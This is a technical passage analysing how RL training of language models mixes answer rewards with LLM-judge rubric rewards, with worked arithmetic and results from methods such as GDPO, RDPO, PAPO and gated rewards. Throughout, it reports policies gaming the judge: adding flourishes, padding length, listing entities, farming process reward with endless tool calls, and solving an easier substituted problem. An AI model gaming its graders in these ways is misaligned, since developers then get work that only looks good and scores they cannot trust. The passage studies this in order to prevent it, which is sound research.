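The starting state is the prompt, so Φ(*s*₀) is the same for every response in the group, but the final state is the finished response, so Φ(*s*_N) can vary. Grześ shows that Φ(*s*_N) has to be zero. In his example, one ending earns 100 and has a potential of 10, and another earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 110 and 1,000 (plus the same constant), so training favors the ending that earns nothing.

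A rubric bonus is a leftover potential of this kind. A finished response is worth an extra 0.4 if it contains the flourish. To meet the condition, the training code would have to add 0.4 when the policy writes the flourish and subtract it before the response ends. All responses to a prompt would then receive the same total from shaping, and subtracting the group mean would remove it. In ordinary GRPO, where each response has a single reward, an added reward that satisfies the theorem therefore has no effect. It could only help an algorithm that credits individual steps. Computing separate advantages doesn't make the bonus meet the condition, since the code still never subtracts the 0.4.

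A bonus that fails the condition doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. In the four-response example, the best policy under the mixed reward answers correctly and adds the flourish, and that policy was already among the best when only the answer counted. But a correct answer without the flourish is no longer optimal. The bonus does harm if the flourish takes up space needed to solve the problem, or if the policy can't solve the problem and learns to write flourishes instead. Ng and colleagues asked for a guarantee that holds in any task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in one given task. Some rubric items will belong to that set, but a developer would have to show this for the specific item and task.

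An added reward can also look like proper shaping and still ruin a policy through the standard deviation. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. At each step the agent predicted what it would see next, and a program scored the prediction's accuracy. The extra reward was 0.1 times the change in that score from one step to the next. Over an episode it could total at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task.

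Every ALFWorld run that kept both this reward and the usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly, but their final success rate was at most 1%. Lowering the reward's weight to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help. When every attempt in a group failed, the task rewards were tied and only this reward varied, so dividing by the standard deviation cancelled its weight.

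Wang gives two reasons why the theorem offered no protection. The potential depended on the agent's own predictions, and so on the policy as well as the state. The code also normalised the rewards of single steps, which the bound on their sum does not limit. Removing only the division from this normalisation restored success to its level without the prediction reward, although the code still subtracted the same mean. The experiment used a mixed reward with a program as the checker, so it does not test SRaR, but it does show that the same baseline can accompany either complete collapse or normal training.

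### What separation protects

Part of what Xie and colleagues claim is sound. When the advantages are computed separately, the judge's scores cannot change the answer term. In a group split evenly between right and wrong answers, that term is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, however erratic the rubric scores are.

A mixed reward has no such protection. Suppose the rubric credit is unrelated to correctness and has a standard deviation of 1, twice that of the main reward. The totals then have a standard deviation of about 1.12, and dividing by it shrinks the average advantage gap between right and wrong answers from 2 to 0.89. The noise from the rubric also has a standard deviation of 0.89, as large as the gap. With separate advantages, the gap stays at 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so separation halves the noise relative to the gap.

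Separation helped in this case because the rubric credit varied more than the main reward. With the flourish, the credit varied less, and separation made things worse. Whole-response credit in SRaR can range from −1.0 to 1.8, which is wide compared with an answer reward of 0 or 1, so separation may well have helped Xie and colleagues by reducing the rubric's influence.

The other benefit of separation is that the scales of the two terms are known. By Proposition Q.3 in the same appendix, the answer's advantages have a mean square of 1 over the group, as do the rubric's advantages for each step. A weight on the rubric term then means much the same thing from one prompt to the next, even if one rubric has three items and another has twelve. The result doesn't hold when either reward is constant within the group, because the proof then divides by zero. If all the answers are right, for example,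 the answer term is zero and the whole update comes from the rubric, as it does with a mixed reward.

The policy may not learn from the answer even when the rubric leaves the answer's advantage unchanged, because training uses the sum of the two advantages. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that separately normalised rewards strengthen each other in the sum when they are positively correlated and weaken each other when they are negatively correlated. If a group has two right answers that are plain and two wrong ones that have the flourish, the answer's advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1 and the rubric's are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Every sum is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With a mixed reward and a rubric credit of 0.4, the totals are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4, which normalise to advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as without the rubric.

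A smaller weight on the rubric term prevents this. With a weight of 0.4, the sums in that group are 0.6, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. In the original group of four, they are 0.6, 1.4, −1.4 and −0.6, which are the mixed-reward advantages multiplied by a constant. In any group where both rewards vary, setting the weight to the rubric reward's standard deviation divided by the answer reward's reproduces the balance of the mixed reward exactly. Using separate advantages is therefore equivalent to mixing the rewards in a different ratio, which changes from group to group unless the developer adjusts the weight. A lower weight reduces the gain from gaming, but with any weight *w* above zero, B still leads A by 2*w* in the original group.

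## How much weight the judge's signal gets

Gaming an item earns some reward whether advantages are mixed or separate, so the damage depends on how large that reward is relative to the reward for a right answer. Developers set this ratio when they scale the rewards and choose a weight for the judge's signal, often without noticing how the two choices interact. They can also change the weight during training.

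### Putting every reward on the same scale

GDPO, from Liu and colleagues, is the usual starting point for separate normalisation. It normalises each reward within its group, adds the results and rescales the sums across the whole training batch. Developers can also weight each reward before the addition. The sums in every group already average zero, so the rescaling only divides every sum in the batch by the same number. This stops the updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

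Liu and colleagues argue that mixing rewards before normalising them erases distinctions. Suppose a group has two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and the first response earns neither. The totals are 0 and 1 if the second response earns one reward, and 0 and 2 if it earns both. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages the same in both cases. Normalising each reward separately makes them twice as large when the second response earns both, which Liu and colleagues consider the right signal. They also count the distinct sets of advantages that each method can produce in larger groups, and GDPO produces far more.

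But a higher count doesn't always mean a better signal. In the earlier example with four responses and a flourish worth 0.4, the mixed reward gives four different advantages. Separate normalisation with equal weights gives only three, because it gives the plain right answer the same advantage as the wrong answer with the flourish.

GDPO also fails on one of the paper's own examples. Three responses each have a total reward of 1, the first two from one reward and the third from the other. GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, as a mixed reward does, although Liu and colleagues say otherwise. The first reward's advantages are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and the second's are −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, so they sum to zero for each response. This happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every response. Telling such responses apart requires unequal weights or a third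 reward.

The experiments are stronger evidence for GDPO. On the tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% under ordinary GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its responses correctly, compared with 76.3%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO.

Liu and colleagues also trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, the hardest of the five benchmarks.

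| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model, but it did not restore accuracy on these problems to its starting level. Its average accuracy across the five benchmarks was 3.2 points higher than GRPO's for the smallest model and less than 1 point higher for the other two.

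Separate normalisation probably controls length more tightly because it gives rare events more weight. Suppose half of 16 answers are right and one exceeds the length limit. With a mixed reward, exceeding the limit lowers an answer's advantage by exactly as much as being wrong does. With separate normalisation, exceeding the limit lowers it by 4.1, while being wrong lowers it by 2. The extra weight helps eliminate a rare fault, but it is also why a rare flourish received such a large advantage in the earlier group of eight.

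In programming, Liu and colleagues first used two rewards, one for passing tests and one for short correct programs. GDPO passed a larger share of tests than GRPO on four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods had about equal pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer errors and fewer overlong responses. Normalising the rewards separately had given the auxiliary goals more influence, as expected from the arithmetic.

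A program computed every reward in these experiments. The experiments are good evidence that GDPO balances several sound rewards better than a plain sum does, but they don't test what happens when one reward is easy to fool.

### Why easy rewards win at most weights

The mathematics runs also show that a moderate change in weight can have little effect. The length reward was much easier to earn than the accuracy reward. In the smallest model's run, both methods reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy dropped.

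Liu and colleagues then reduced the weight on length for the 7B model. Lowering it to 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. The policy clearly started to write longer answers again only at 0.25.

They attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. A smaller weight reduces a reward's influence on each update, but the policy may still end up in the same place. If the main reward hardly discourages a habit, halving the weight mostly delays the habit. The main reward did discourage the change in length somewhat, because hard problems need longer solutions, and at a weight of 0.25 the effect was visible.

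A one-sentence flourish takes almost nothing away from the main task, and neither do many of the presence items described earlier, such as advice to see a doctor. In CHERRL, too, the size of the bonus mattered less than how naturally the planted feature fitted into good answers. A small weight therefore protects best against items that detract from the main task and worst against harmless padding. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the easy reward only when the model succeeds at the hard one.

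### Skewed and overlapping rewards

In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPO can let a single response dominate the update when a group's scores are lopsided. They also argue that when two rewards partly measure the same thing, GDPO counts the overlap twice by adding them.

In the earlier group of eight, for example, the only response with the flourish accounts for half of the rubric's total push. Bai and colleagues' method, RDPO, replaces the usual division with a calculation based on rank and distance:

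1. Sort the group's scores for one reward and take the gap between each score and the next.
2. Compress the gaps with a logarithm, so that an outlier can't stretch the scale.
3. Place the responses between the bottom and the top of a probability scale, in proportion to the compressed gaps.
4. Convert each position to the matching value of a normal distribution.

For a yes-or-no item, only one gap is above zero, so every response that meets the item is placed at the top of the scale and every other response at the bottom, however many there are of each. A flourish that appears in only one response no longer gets a larger reward for being rare, but it still gets the largest reward the scale allows.

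To deal with overlap, RDPO keeps a running estimate of how the rewards vary together and uses it to transform them into uncorrelated signals, a step called whitening. It then adds the signals. This does less than it seems to when there are only two rewards. If they have the same scale and a correlation of *ρ*, whitening and adding gives

$$\frac{A_1 + A_2}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}$$

When a task has two rewards on the same scale, whitening gives GDPO's plain sum divided by a constant. This doesn't affect which response in a group scores highest or how much the judge's reward counts relative to the answer reward, but it does change how much that kind of task counts relative to the others in the batch. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5, the task's updates shrink by 18%, and if the correlation is −0.5, they grow by 41%. Three of the four kinds of task in Bai and colleagues' training mixture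 had exactly two rewards, so whitening could change the balance within those tasks only if the earlier steps had left the two rewards on different scales.

Bai and colleagues first tried RDPO on a small internal model.

| | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.6 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 83.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 60.4 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 82.9 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 85.4 |
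| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 12.9 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 30.1 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 21.5 |

RDPO improved instruction following the most, but it scored worst on creative writing, where every method did worse than the model before training. Bai and colleagues list the six benchmarks on which RDPO beat GDPO but omit creative writing.

RDPO was then tested on LongCat-Flash, a large model from the Chinese company Meituan, and compared with GRPO but not GDPO. This time creative writing improved from 82.5% to 89.0%, and the score on hard prompts rose from 65.8% to 76.1%. The score on WritingBench, another writing test, rose from 84.1% to 87.6%. Mathematics and coding results were mixed, with differences of less than 3 points in either direction.

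The biggest gains are on tests that language models grade, and much of the training signal for writing came from a rubric judge and a learned reward model. Some of the improvement may therefore be a better fit to what such graders score highly. The training also restricted auxiliary credit for responses that did badly on the main task, which would have limited the harm from gaming under either algorithm.

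Bai and colleagues regard equal influence for every reward as the ideal and score aggregation methods by how close they come to it. That makes sense if all the rewards deserve equal influence, but if a policy can fool the judge, a developer usually wants the judge's reward to have less influence than the others.

### A weight after normalisation

The simplest way to reduce the judge's influence is to normalise both rewards and then multiply the judge's reward by a small number. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with a weight of 0.2 in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to classify long documents and explain its decisions. The documents were contracts, peer reviews of research papers and hospital discharge summaries.

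The main reward was 1 for the right label and −1 for a wrong one. In one variant, GPT-4o-mini also rated the explanation from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, meaning whether every claim in it could be traced to the document. In the earlier four-response example, a weight of 0.2 gives these advantages:

| Response | Answer's advantage | 0.2 × rubric's advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, plain | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
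| B: right, flourish | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| C: wrong, plain | −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| D: wrong, flourish | −1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The plain right answer is now far ahead of the wrong answer with the flourish, whereas they were tied with equal weights. B still leads A by 0.4. The weight also corrects the problem in the earlier group of eight, where the only answer with a flourish was wrong. That answer's advantage falls from 1.65 to −0.47, and each right answer's advantage is 0.92.

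A weight of 0.2 doesn't guarantee the right sign in every group, though. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct, and one of the correct answers is the only one of the eight without the flourish. That answer gains 0.38 for being correct and loses 0.53 for lacking the flourish, for a total of −0.15.

There is a simple safe limit. In a group of *G* responses, no rubric advantage can be larger than √(*G* − 1) in either direction. As long as the group has both right and wrong answers, every answer advantage is at least 1/√(*G* − 1) in size. A single rubric reward therefore can't reverse the sign of any answer's advantage if its weight satisfies

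$$w < \frac{1}{G-1}$$

For groups of four, the limit is 0.33. It falls to 0.14 for groups of eight, the size Zhou and colleagues used, and to 0.07 for groups of 16. Larger groups need smaller weights because a rubric score can be rarer in them, and so more extreme.

In tied groups, applying the weight after normalisation limits the judge's signal much better than adding a small credit to a mixed reward. If all four answers are right and two have the flourish, the advantages are 0.2 and −0.2 instead of 1 and −1. GDPO's rescaling across the batch partly reverses this reduction when ties are common. If three quarters of the groups in a batch are tied, it scales the 0.2 up to about 0.37. The advantages for right answers in the other groups grow by the same factor, so their ratio to the flourish's advantage stays the same.

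Zhou and colleagues go further and remove tied groups. Their training code discards groups in which all eight labels are right or all are wrong, and calls the judge only for the rest. At the start of reinforcement learning, between 72% and 81% of groups were tied, depending on the type of document. Without the filter, the judge's scores alone would have determined which responses to favour in those groups. Filtering first also halved the cost of judging, though a full run still needed about 33,000 judge calls.

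Training with the judge improved the explanations without a clear gain in classification. Zhou and colleagues had a different model rate each explanation against evidence that the policy had never seen. The average rating rose from 3.44 to 3.72 out of 5 for peer reviews and from 4.31 to 4.33 for discharge summaries, while classification scores stayed similar. For contracts, the run with the judge started from a different policy, so the comparison is unclear.

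A second judge and separate evidence make it less likely that the gain for peer reviews came only from gaming. But each configuration had only one run, and no run used a weight above 0.2, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping the weight that low prevented any harm. The standard version of the system omits the auxiliary judge, which avoids the extra judge calls.

### Not dividing at all

Cursor dropped the division by the standard deviation when training its coding model, Composer 2, to avoid the division's effect in tied groups. This effect was a practical concern because, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the training used many auxiliary rewards. These included rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished.

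A further penalty discouraged slow work. It depended on *x*, a weighted combination of the response's tokens, tool calls and turns:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

The constants *k* and *q* set how quickly the curve flattens. Each extra tool call adds a large penalty on an easy task that needs only a few calls, and a small one on a task that needs hundreds. Cursor found that the penalty led the model to work more efficiently, for example by making several tool calls at once.

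The table compares the designs in the four-response example. A lead is the difference in advantage that a right answer or a flourish makes when everything else is equal. The figures for separate advantages leave out GDPO's rescaling across the batch.

| Design | Lead from a right answer, half right | Lead from the flourish, half right | Lead from the flourish, all right | All right, credit cut from 0.4 to 0.01 |
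|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, divided | 1.86 | 0.74 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate, equal weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate, weight 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mixed, not divided | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

Without division, an auxiliary reward has the same size relative to the reward for a right answer in every group, and a trivial difference in score has only a trivial effect. A weight applied after normalisation only limits how much such a difference can count. This matters for graded scores like the faithfulness ratings, which can differ by tiny amounts.

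The drawback is that developers have to choose the size of every reward correctly, because nothing rescales a reward that is too small. For example, the format reward failed to improve in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling run without division, where the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was only 0 or 1. None of the trained model's test responses had the correct format, although accuracy was only slightly lower than under ordinary GRPO (29.3% against 30.2%). A likely reason is that division had boosted the format reward in groups where the correctness scores were close together, and without this boost the format reward was too small to matter.

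Dropping the division also reduces the emphasis on rare successes. A single right answer among four has an advantage of 0.75 instead of 1.73.

Dropping the division didn't prevent unwanted behaviour in Composer 2's training either. The model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at one point it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits during training and sometimes added a reward to correct them, but each added reward was another one the policy could learn to game. Cursor does not report what caused the habits. A length penalty that penalises thinking more heavily than code could push reasoning into comments, but that is a guess. Cursor also reports no comparison run with the division left in, so the case for dropping it rests on the arithmetic.

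### Reducing the weight during training

All of these designs keep the judge's influence constant throughout training. But the judge's signal may help early on, when the policy has a lot to learn from it, and hurt later, when the policy has learned what the judge rewards. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested whether reducing the weight over time helps.

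They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. In some tasks, the model had to select, arrange or trim shots. The longest task, Fine Cut, required a finished edit with sound and transitions, and took the untrained model an average of 87 turns. The main reward was a score for the finished work, from a program, a language-model judge or both. The auxiliary reward was a *process reward*, for which a second judge gave each turn 1 for progress that the evidence supported, 0 for routine work or −1 for a mistake.

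The training code already followed much of the advice above. It normalised the process reward separately, by comparing the same turn number across eight attempts at a task, and then multiplied it by a weight. In one run, the weight was 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to 0.06 by update 25 and reached zero at update 30. The table gives results on 81 tasks from films not in the training data.

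| | Main reward only | Process weight fixed | Process weight reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Selecting shots | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Fine Cut | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Attempts that hit a limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52 | 166 | 100 |
| Turns with a self-correction phrase | 19.0% | 24.8% | 36.0% |

With a fixed weight, the policy kept inspecting footage and calling tools, and often ran out of turns or text before delivering anything. After update 30, its process reward continued to rise while its main reward fell. The judge's instructions help explain this, because they let a turn earn credit for any new observation relevant to the task and penalized repetition only when the agent ran exactly the same command and got the same output three times in a row. An agent could therefore keep earning credit by looking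 at a slightly different frame each time.

This is direct evidence that reward hacking can occur even with a separate baseline, separate normalisation and a weight below 1. The fixed process reward still helped on Fine Cut. Zhao and colleagues suggest that credit for individual turns matters most there, because long attempts mix good and bad turns that a single score for the whole attempt can't distinguish.

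Reducing the weight to zero kept that benefit and removed most of the damage. Scores on Fine Cut improved further, and scores on the other three kinds of task were about the same as with the main reward alone (0.568 against 0.559 on average). Some habits persisted after the reward that produced them was removed. The policy still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the one trained on the main reward alone, and it used self-correction phrases more often than either of the other policies. Once the weight is zero, training discourages a habit only if it hurts the main score.

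The schedule needs good timing. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, and tested the schedule on the same tasks. A developer with a new task would have to do such a run first, or watch for the moment when the auxiliary reward rises and the main reward stops improving. Zhao and colleagues also trained each version with only one random seed. The collapse under a fixed weight is too large for this to matter much, but the schedule's 0.034 lead in average score over training on the main reward alone is less certain.

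Reducing the weight to zero also assumes that the judge's signal is there to improve the main score. That suits a process reward that helps an agent learn to use its tools, but it is less suitable for Cursor's rewards for style and communication. The main reward does not measure those qualities, so training could undo them once the auxiliary reward is gone.

Sometimes it makes sense to increase an auxiliary weight instead. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, trained models to turn an image into a short list of facts and then answer a question from the list alone. The weight on rewards tied to the answer from the list rose steadily from 0 to 1, while the weight on the ordinary answer and format rewards fell from 1 to 0. This gave the model time to learn to write usable lists before training began to favour short ones.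 The list-based rewards could safely take over because they were zero unless the answer from the list was correct.

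## Crediting the rubric only when the answer is correct

*Gating* means giving auxiliary credit only to responses that succeed on the main reward. Liu and colleagues recommend it for rewards that are much easier to earn than the main one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training language models with reinforcement learning, also recommends gating, after a run that simply added rewards for good behaviour to the reward for a right answer. At step 1302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. It says changing the reward weights "just relocates the hack", because the policy can still collect the behavioural rewards with a wrong answer.

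### Three kinds of gate

Developers can multiply the main reward by the rubric score, so that a wrong answer always earns zero. They can also add the rubric score to the main reward only when the answer is right. Or they can compute separate advantages and compare rubric scores only among the right answers, so that wrong answers get no rubric advantage. The table applies each method to the usual four responses, where a right answer earns 1 and the flourish earns 0.4.

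| Response | Advantage: scores multiplied | Advantage: credit added if right | Advantage: rubric compared among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, plain | −0.58 | 0.65 | 0 |
| B: right, flourish | 1.73 | 1.30 | 2 |
| C: wrong, plain | −0.58 | −0.97 | −1 |
| D: wrong, flourish | −0.58 | −0.97 | −1 |

D gains nothing from its flourish under any of the three gates, but B still scores higher than A under all of them. Multiplication lowers A's reward the most, because A has a right answer but no rubric credit and so earns zero, the same as a wrong answer.

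Adding credit only to right answers lowers B's lead over A only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.65. The net push towards the flourish falls by more than half, from 0.74 to 0.33, because the update now pushes it down by 0.97 in D instead of 0.56. This protection comes entirely from wrong answers, so it fades as the policy improves. If all four answers are right, every response is eligible for credit, and the advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1, the same as without the restriction. If all four are wrong, no response earns credit and the policy learns nothing from the flourish.

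A gate also doesn't guarantee that a right answer has a positive advantage. *StructReward* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images, gives 0.25 for a right answer and, only if the answer is right, adds up to 0.86 for matching the steps of a reference solution. It also gives 0.10 for correct format, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose four responses all have the correct format. Two reach the right answer by the reference steps, a third reaches it by a different method, and the fourth is wrong. Their rewards are 1.21, 1.21, 0.35 and 0.10, so the third response has an advantage of about −0.7.

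### Process-Aware Policy Optimization

The best-tested method that compares rubric scores only among right answers is Process-Aware Policy Optimization, from Tan, Yu and colleagues, in *PAPO*. Their rubric is a single scale. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, sees the problem, a reference solution and the response, and gives 1 for a fully correct solution, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with fatal errors. Write *r* for the main reward, *u* for the judge's score and *C* for the set of right answers in the group. A right answer has the advantage

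$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + \frac{u_i - \text{mean}_C(u)}{\text{std}_C(u)}$$

A wrong answer gets only the first term. The second term also disappears if the group has fewer than two right answers.

Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems with the judge's score as the whole reward. The model's accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. Then its responses grew much longer and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's score rose to its maximum.

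The collapsed policy had learned to solve a different problem from the one it was given. When Tan and colleagues gave it a number theory problem whose answer is 1, all three sampled responses began with relevant work, then drifted to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and ended with that exercise's answer, 2. The judge apparently gave a high score to a tidy solution to an easy problem, even though it had been given the real problem and its solution.

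Process-Aware Policy Optimization avoided this collapse and reached 51.3%, compared with 46.3% for training on the answer alone. The answer-only policy peaked at step 750 and had fallen to 43.0% by step 1090, when the other policy was still near its best. The advantage held for other models too:

| Model | OlympiadBench: answer only | OlympiadBench: with gated rubric | Six-test average: answer only | Six-test average: with gated rubric |
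|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.3 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.3 | 51.3 | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.3 | 59.8 | 47.1 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.0 | 61.1 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.2 | 73.4 | 57.5 | 61.5 |

These are averages over three training seeds. The OlympiadBench gains are all above 3 points and the standard deviations are at most 1.6, so this is much firmer evidence than the single runs reported for most of the methods discussed so far.

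In ablations on Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying the judge's score by correctness gave 46.7%, almost the same as rewarding the answer alone. Computing separate advantages for the answer and the rubric, but normalising the judge's score over the whole group with wrong answers counted as 0, gave 49.6%. The full method, which compares the judge's scores only among right answers, added another 1.7 points. Halving the weight of the rubric's advantage lowered the score by about 3 points, and using groups of four instead of eight lowered it by about 4. A stronger judge with a five-level scale raised the score to 54.7%.

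Tan and colleagues attribute the failure of multiplication partly to groups in which every answer is right and the judge's scores are similar, where they say the advantages stay close to zero. The arithmetic doesn't support this. When every answer is right, the product is just the judge's score, and GRPO rescales even small differences in it to full size. Multiplication and Process-Aware Policy Optimization then give exactly the same advantages. The 4.6-point gap between them must come from groups that also contain wrong answers, where multiplication gives the rubric less influence. For example, if two right answers have scores of 1 and 0.5 and two other answers are wrong, the better solution's advantage is 1.21 higher than the other's under multiplication and 2 higher under Process-Aware Policy Optimization. The gain over multiplication therefore looks like another effect of how much weight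 the judge's signal gets.

That weight can be too high in larger groups. If 12 of 16 answers are right and only one of the 12 lacks the flourish, that answer has an advantage of −2.74, while each wrong answer has −1.73. The update then discourages a right answer more strongly than a wrong one. In groups of eight, which Tan and colleagues used, a right answer always has a higher advantage than a wrong one, though sometimes only slightly.

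### Why a signal in all-right groups can be welcome

Cursor treated the signal from tied groups as a problem in training Composer 2, but Tan and colleagues want an auxiliary signal in those groups. A lucky guess and a careful derivation earn the same main reward, and only the rubric can separate them. In Tan and colleagues' answer-only run, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, so fewer and fewer responses were left to learn from. With the rubric, the share was about 44%.

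The case depends on the judge recognising the better solution. Three people graded 500 responses on the same scale without seeing the judge's scores, and the judge matched their majority verdict on 94.6% of the 332 responses with a right answer. This is a good result, but the responses came from the base model. A policy trained on the judge's scores for a thousand steps could produce responses that are harder to grade.

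The trained policy did change its style. Among OlympiadBench problems that both policies solved, 47.7% of its responses contained an explicit verification, compared with 22.7% for the policy given answer-only training. In the example Tan and colleagues print, the policy does a real check by substituting *x* = 9 into the original equation and evaluating both logarithms. They don't report how many of the other checks could have caught a mistake.

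They did test whether any signal would do. In the runs below, another score replaced the judge's, with all other settings the same.

| Added signal | Best OlympiadBench score | Score at step 1090 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Judge's score, right answers only | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Random score with three levels, right answers only | 42.4 | 37.4 |
| Length, right answers only | 47.0 | 40.5 |
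| Length, whole group | 43.1 | 1.7 |

A response can be made longer without solving the problem, so length is a fair stand-in for a gamed rubric item. Rewarding length across the whole group destroyed the policy. Gating the reward, so that it applied only among correct answers, did far less damage, but the policy still performed worse than the one trained with no auxiliary signal.

Leng and colleagues found the same weakness in their reward for short responses, which only correct answers could earn in mathematics. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for the three models they trained.

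| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 37.2 | 33.7 |
| GDPO | 41.3 | 46.6 | 50.2 |
| Process-Aware Policy Optimization | 39.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| CONCUR | 48.8 | 56.4 | 56.5 |

Process-Aware Policy Optimization scored lowest of the seven existing methods tested, on all three models. A likely reason is that it normalises the auxiliary reward only among right answers, the same feature that helped it with a good judge. When GDPO normalises a gated length score over the whole group, much of the score just repeats the difference between right and wrong answers. Normalising it only among right answers removes this overlap, so the score's full weight goes to ranking right answers by length.

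CONCUR, the method Leng and colleagues propose, does the reverse. After normalising the auxiliary scores, it takes all the responses that have the maximum main reward and gives each of them their average score. It also evens out any scores that would rank a response above one with a higher main reward. For the four responses with the flourish, A and B end up with the same advantage, and so do C and D. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero. This removes the gain from gaming, but it also stops the rubric from distinguishing between right answers. When the main reward is just right or wrong, the auxiliary reward only changes the size of the update from group to group, so a developer could get much the same result by leaving it out.

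### What happens without the gate

A direct test of gating needs two runs that differ only in whether wrong answers earn rubric credit. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, ran this comparison on questions about very long collections of documents. To answer, the model has to follow a chain of eight links between Wikipedia articles. The rubric is a list of the people, places and other entities along the chain, and a response's score *u* is the share of them that it mentions, divided by the highest share in its group. The reward is

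$$R = \begin{cases} 0.7\,r + 0.3\,u & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

In the comparison run, wrong answers earned the 0.3*u* as well. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

| Test | Untrained | Answer only | Rubric for every response | Rubric for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | 33.2 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 41.8 |
| MRCR | 36.2 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 45.8 |
| FRAMES | 76.7 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
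| LongBench v2 | 41.7 | 40.7 | 45.5 | 44.1 |
| LongReason | 78.5 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Average | 53.3 | 53.7 | 57.1 | 59.0 |

Removing the gate lowered the average by 1.9 points, with the largest losses on AA-LCR and MRCR. But using the rubric without a gate still beat rewarding the answer alone by 3.4 points, so the rubric was useful here even when it gave credit for wrong answers. Raising the rubric's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 with the gate in place hurt about as much as removing the gate, also lowering the average to 57.1.

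Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to gaming, in which the policy lists entities from the documents instead of reasoning about them. As evidence, they note that the run without a gate ended with a higher combined reward although its answer and rubric scores were both lower. Part of that difference in reward comes from the scoring itself, because the run without a gate also receives rubric credit for wrong answers. If half the answers are right and every response has a rubric score of 0.8, the average reward is 0.47 with the gate and 0.59 without it, for identical responses. The lower rubric score counts against their explanation, since a policy that had learned to list the right entities should have scored higher on the rubric. More likely, credit for wrong answers made it harder for the policy to learn what makes an answer right.

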